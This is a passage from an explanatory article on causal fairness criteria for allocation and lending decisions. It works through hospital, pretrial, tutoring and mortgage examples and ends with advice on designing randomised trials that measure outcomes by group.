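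The most practical answer is that the college can find the dominating rule only if it knows each applicant's chance of graduating. If its records understate that chance for one group, the rule that appears to dominate may actually be worse, much as Liu and colleagues found for a bank that underestimates repayment. A causal criterion can help reveal such errors even if nobody enforces it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal definitions partly because they make the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit.

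Viviano and Bradic, in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), offer a compromise. They find the rules under which neither group can do better without the other doing worse, then choose the fairest of those. This avoids losses that benefit nobody.

### Allocating by expected benefit

In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plecko and Bareinboim start from the benefit, Δ, and require people with the same expected benefit to have the same chance of treatment:

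P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, A = 1), for every δ

They call this benefit fairness. To satisfy it, a hospital treats patients in order of Δ until places run out and holds a lottery among those tied for the last places, with the same odds in each group. No rule with the same number of places produces better expected outcomes. Unlike principal fairness, benefit fairness does not require knowing a patient's stratum. The hospital must still estimate how treatment changes the risk of patients with each record, which requires ignorability and enough treated and untreated patients of each kind.

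In one example, a hospital can operate on half its cancer patients. The chance that surgery saves a patient rises with severity, from zero to one-third, and is the same for men and women of equal severity. Men are more severely ill on average because regular screening detects women's cancer earlier. If the hospital operates on the patients who would benefit most, it therefore operates on 75 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women.

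The clinicians may consider this unfair and either limit the gap or remove the effect of screening. To remove it, they give each woman the benefit of a man at the same rank of severity. The example's equations imply these results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Rule | Men operated on | Women operated on | Men saved | Women saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit | 750 | 250 | 194 | 56 |
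| Gap of at most 20 percentage points | 600 | 400 | 166 | 77 |
| Effect of screening removed | 500 | 500 | 144 | 88 |

The last rule saves 32 more women and 50 fewer men than the first. It puts a woman with a severity of 0.3 ahead of a man with a severity of 0.7 for surgery, although surgery is more than twice as likely to save him. It also relies on the assumption that each woman would have kept her rank if she had been a man, which no trial of the surgery can test.

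Benefit fairness can leave a disadvantage in place when an obstacle reduces what a group gains. In the tutoring example, the early bus makes pupils from poorer homes miss sessions, so they benefit less. The school can therefore give all 40 places to group 1 and still satisfy benefit fairness, even though the bus is the reason the pupils from poorer homes get none.

### Equalising welfare instead of decisions

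Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, replace the decision with a measure of how well the person ends up, W, and a threshold τ for an acceptable result. Their version of demographic parity requires

P(W ≥ τ | A = 0) = P(W ≥ τ | A = 1)

Their version of equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people for whom some available decision would be good for both them and the decision-maker. In the pretrial case, if the good result is release for the defendant and no new crime for the judge, these are the people who would not offend if released. The criterion then amounts to equal false positive rates measured against Y0.

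Measuring qualification this way reveals disparities that recorded outcomes can hide. Suppose each group has 100 safe defendants and 100 preventable ones. The court detains 40 safe and 20 preventable defendants in group 0, and 20 safe and 60 preventable defendants in group 1. Among defendants with no recorded offence, it has released half of each group, 60 of 120 in group 0 and 80 of 160 in group 1. The records look fair even though the court detained twice as many safe defendants in group 0. This is because it also released more preventable defendants in that group, 80 compared with 40, and they offended and so were left out of the comparison.

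Blandin and Kash tested welfare parity on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications. They counted refusing a good borrower as a loss of 1 and lending to a bad one as a loss of 5, and treated any result other than a default as acceptable. Two support vector machines were more accurate than two decision trees and came closer to demographic parity and equal opportunity. But the decision trees had lower total losses and spread defaults more evenly between men and women. A lender that cared about those losses would not have faced a conflict between efficiency and welfare parity.

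The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In this experiment a refusal counts as acceptable, so a bank that refused everyone would achieve perfect parity. The equal-opportunity version avoids that problem but leaves out anyone whom no available decision would help. For example, if local prejudice makes a business owner likely to default, she no longer counts as qualified, so the criterion does not protect her. Both versions also require the analyst to predict how each decision would affect a person's welfare.

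### Equal treatment against equal results

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, consider fairness in decisions and fairness in results together. In the main version, they compare people with the same recorded characteristics but from different groups. Action fairness requires these people to have an equal chance of treatment, and outcome fairness requires them to have equal expected outcomes under the rule.

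Both are rarely possible. Let g0 be the difference between the groups' failure rates without a tutor and g1 the difference with one. If pupils with the same record in both groups get a tutor with probability p, the gap in their results is

(1 − p) × g0 + p × g1

This can be zero only if g0 and g1 have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Among the pupils who failed one subject, g0 is 0 and g1 is 20 percentage points, so p must be 0. The school can treat these pupils equally and leave them equally well off only by tutoring none of them. Ranking by risk tutors none of them when there are 80 places, and both groups have more failures than under ranking by benefit.

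Bian and colleagues' method would choose that rule. It first finds the rules for which no alternative reduces one kind of unfairness without increasing the other, then picks the one with the best overall outcome. If some rule is fair in both senses, the method selects it even when everyone would do better under another. Viviano and Bradic put welfare first and fairness second.

The method did better on data from 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for North American students. With admissions capped at 179, an estimated 23 per cent of applicants would work in a start-up afterwards under the unconstrained rule, compared with 22 per cent under the double-fairness rule. Action unfairness, the average squared difference in admission probability between men and women with the same record, fell from 0.68 to 0.09. For a rule without lotteries, changing an applicant's gender would have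 changed the decision in 9 per cent of cases instead of 68 per cent. Outcome unfairness fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Only 89 of the applicants were women, so the estimates of how the programme affected them are uncertain.

The researchers also tried the method on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance records. It sharply reduced both kinds of unfairness at a modest cost in revenue, but the premiums were simulated.

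The method estimates outcomes with and without treatment in each group, so it depends on ignorability. It also treats the recorded characteristics as a fair basis for comparison. If poor schooling lowered one group's interview scores, equal results among applicants with equal scores would not correct that disadvantage. A second version adjusts the characteristics for group membership, but assumes that belonging to a group shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

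### Loan terms as treatments

Two people can both get a loan and still receive very different treatment. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2026), Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues examined the terms lenders offered after approving an application, such as the amount and repayment period. For each woman, they estimated the terms she would have received as a man and whether those terms would have changed the outcome. One version of the calculation changes her income and other characteristics along with her gender, and another keeps them fixed.

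In 2017 mortgage data from New York, women would have been offered about $30,000 more if they had been men. Changing gender alone accounted for only about $7,000. In Texas the figures were $19,000 and $3,000. Approving applicants with a model that satisfied equalized odds hardly changed the New York gap, which was still about $28,000 among those approved.

Larger loans were not always better for the borrower. In the German Credit data, the researchers estimated that 12 per cent of men who defaulted would have repaid on the terms they would have received as women, while 1 per cent of men who repaid would have defaulted. Under those terms, the men's expected interest fell from 496 to 394 marks and the bank's expected loss on a default fell from 1,164 to 940, partly because the loans were smaller. In a larger dataset from the lender Home Credit, an estimated 2.5 per cent of men who defaulted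 would have repaid on the terms they would have received as women.

The method equalises terms by giving members of one group the terms they would have received had they belonged to the other. It relies on a neural network's estimates of those counterfactual terms and outcomes, and it assumes no hidden confounding. It covers only people who received a loan, so it cannot show whom the bank wrongly refused. If lenders have been too cautious with women, adopting women's terms for everyone could extend that caution to men without giving women the larger loans they could have repaid. Majumdar and colleagues suggest testing new terms in small trials, since lenders control the terms.

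### What a trial should measure for each group

A trial of a decision rule should randomise the rule itself. A district could introduce it in a random order, school by school, and use the schools still waiting as the comparison. Within each school, a lottery among some of the eligible pupils would show what the tutoring does. The district should report each of these separately by group:

| Measure | What it shows |
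|---|---|
| Failure rates under the old rule and the new one | Whether the group is better off, as well as how it compares with the other group |
| Failure rates among pupils who lost the lottery | Need, and error rates against Y0 |
| The effect of a tutor at each level of risk | Whether ranking by benefit would choose different pupils |
| Places offered, sessions attended and hours received | Whether a small effect comes from the tutoring or from an obstacle such as the bus |
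| Later results, including those of pupils without a place | Delayed harm, and the cost of being turned down |

A lender would track credit scores and debts instead of grades, continue long enough to see defaults, and record the terms of each loan.

The trial has to be large enough to measure the effect on the smallest group that matters. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 46 to 42 per cent takes about 2,400 pupils from that group under each rule, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Detecting whether one group gained four percentage points more than the other takes about twice as many pupils from each group under each rule. Both numbers rise when whole schools change rules together, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar results. Before the rollout starts, the district should also decide how large a loss in either group would make it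 stop.
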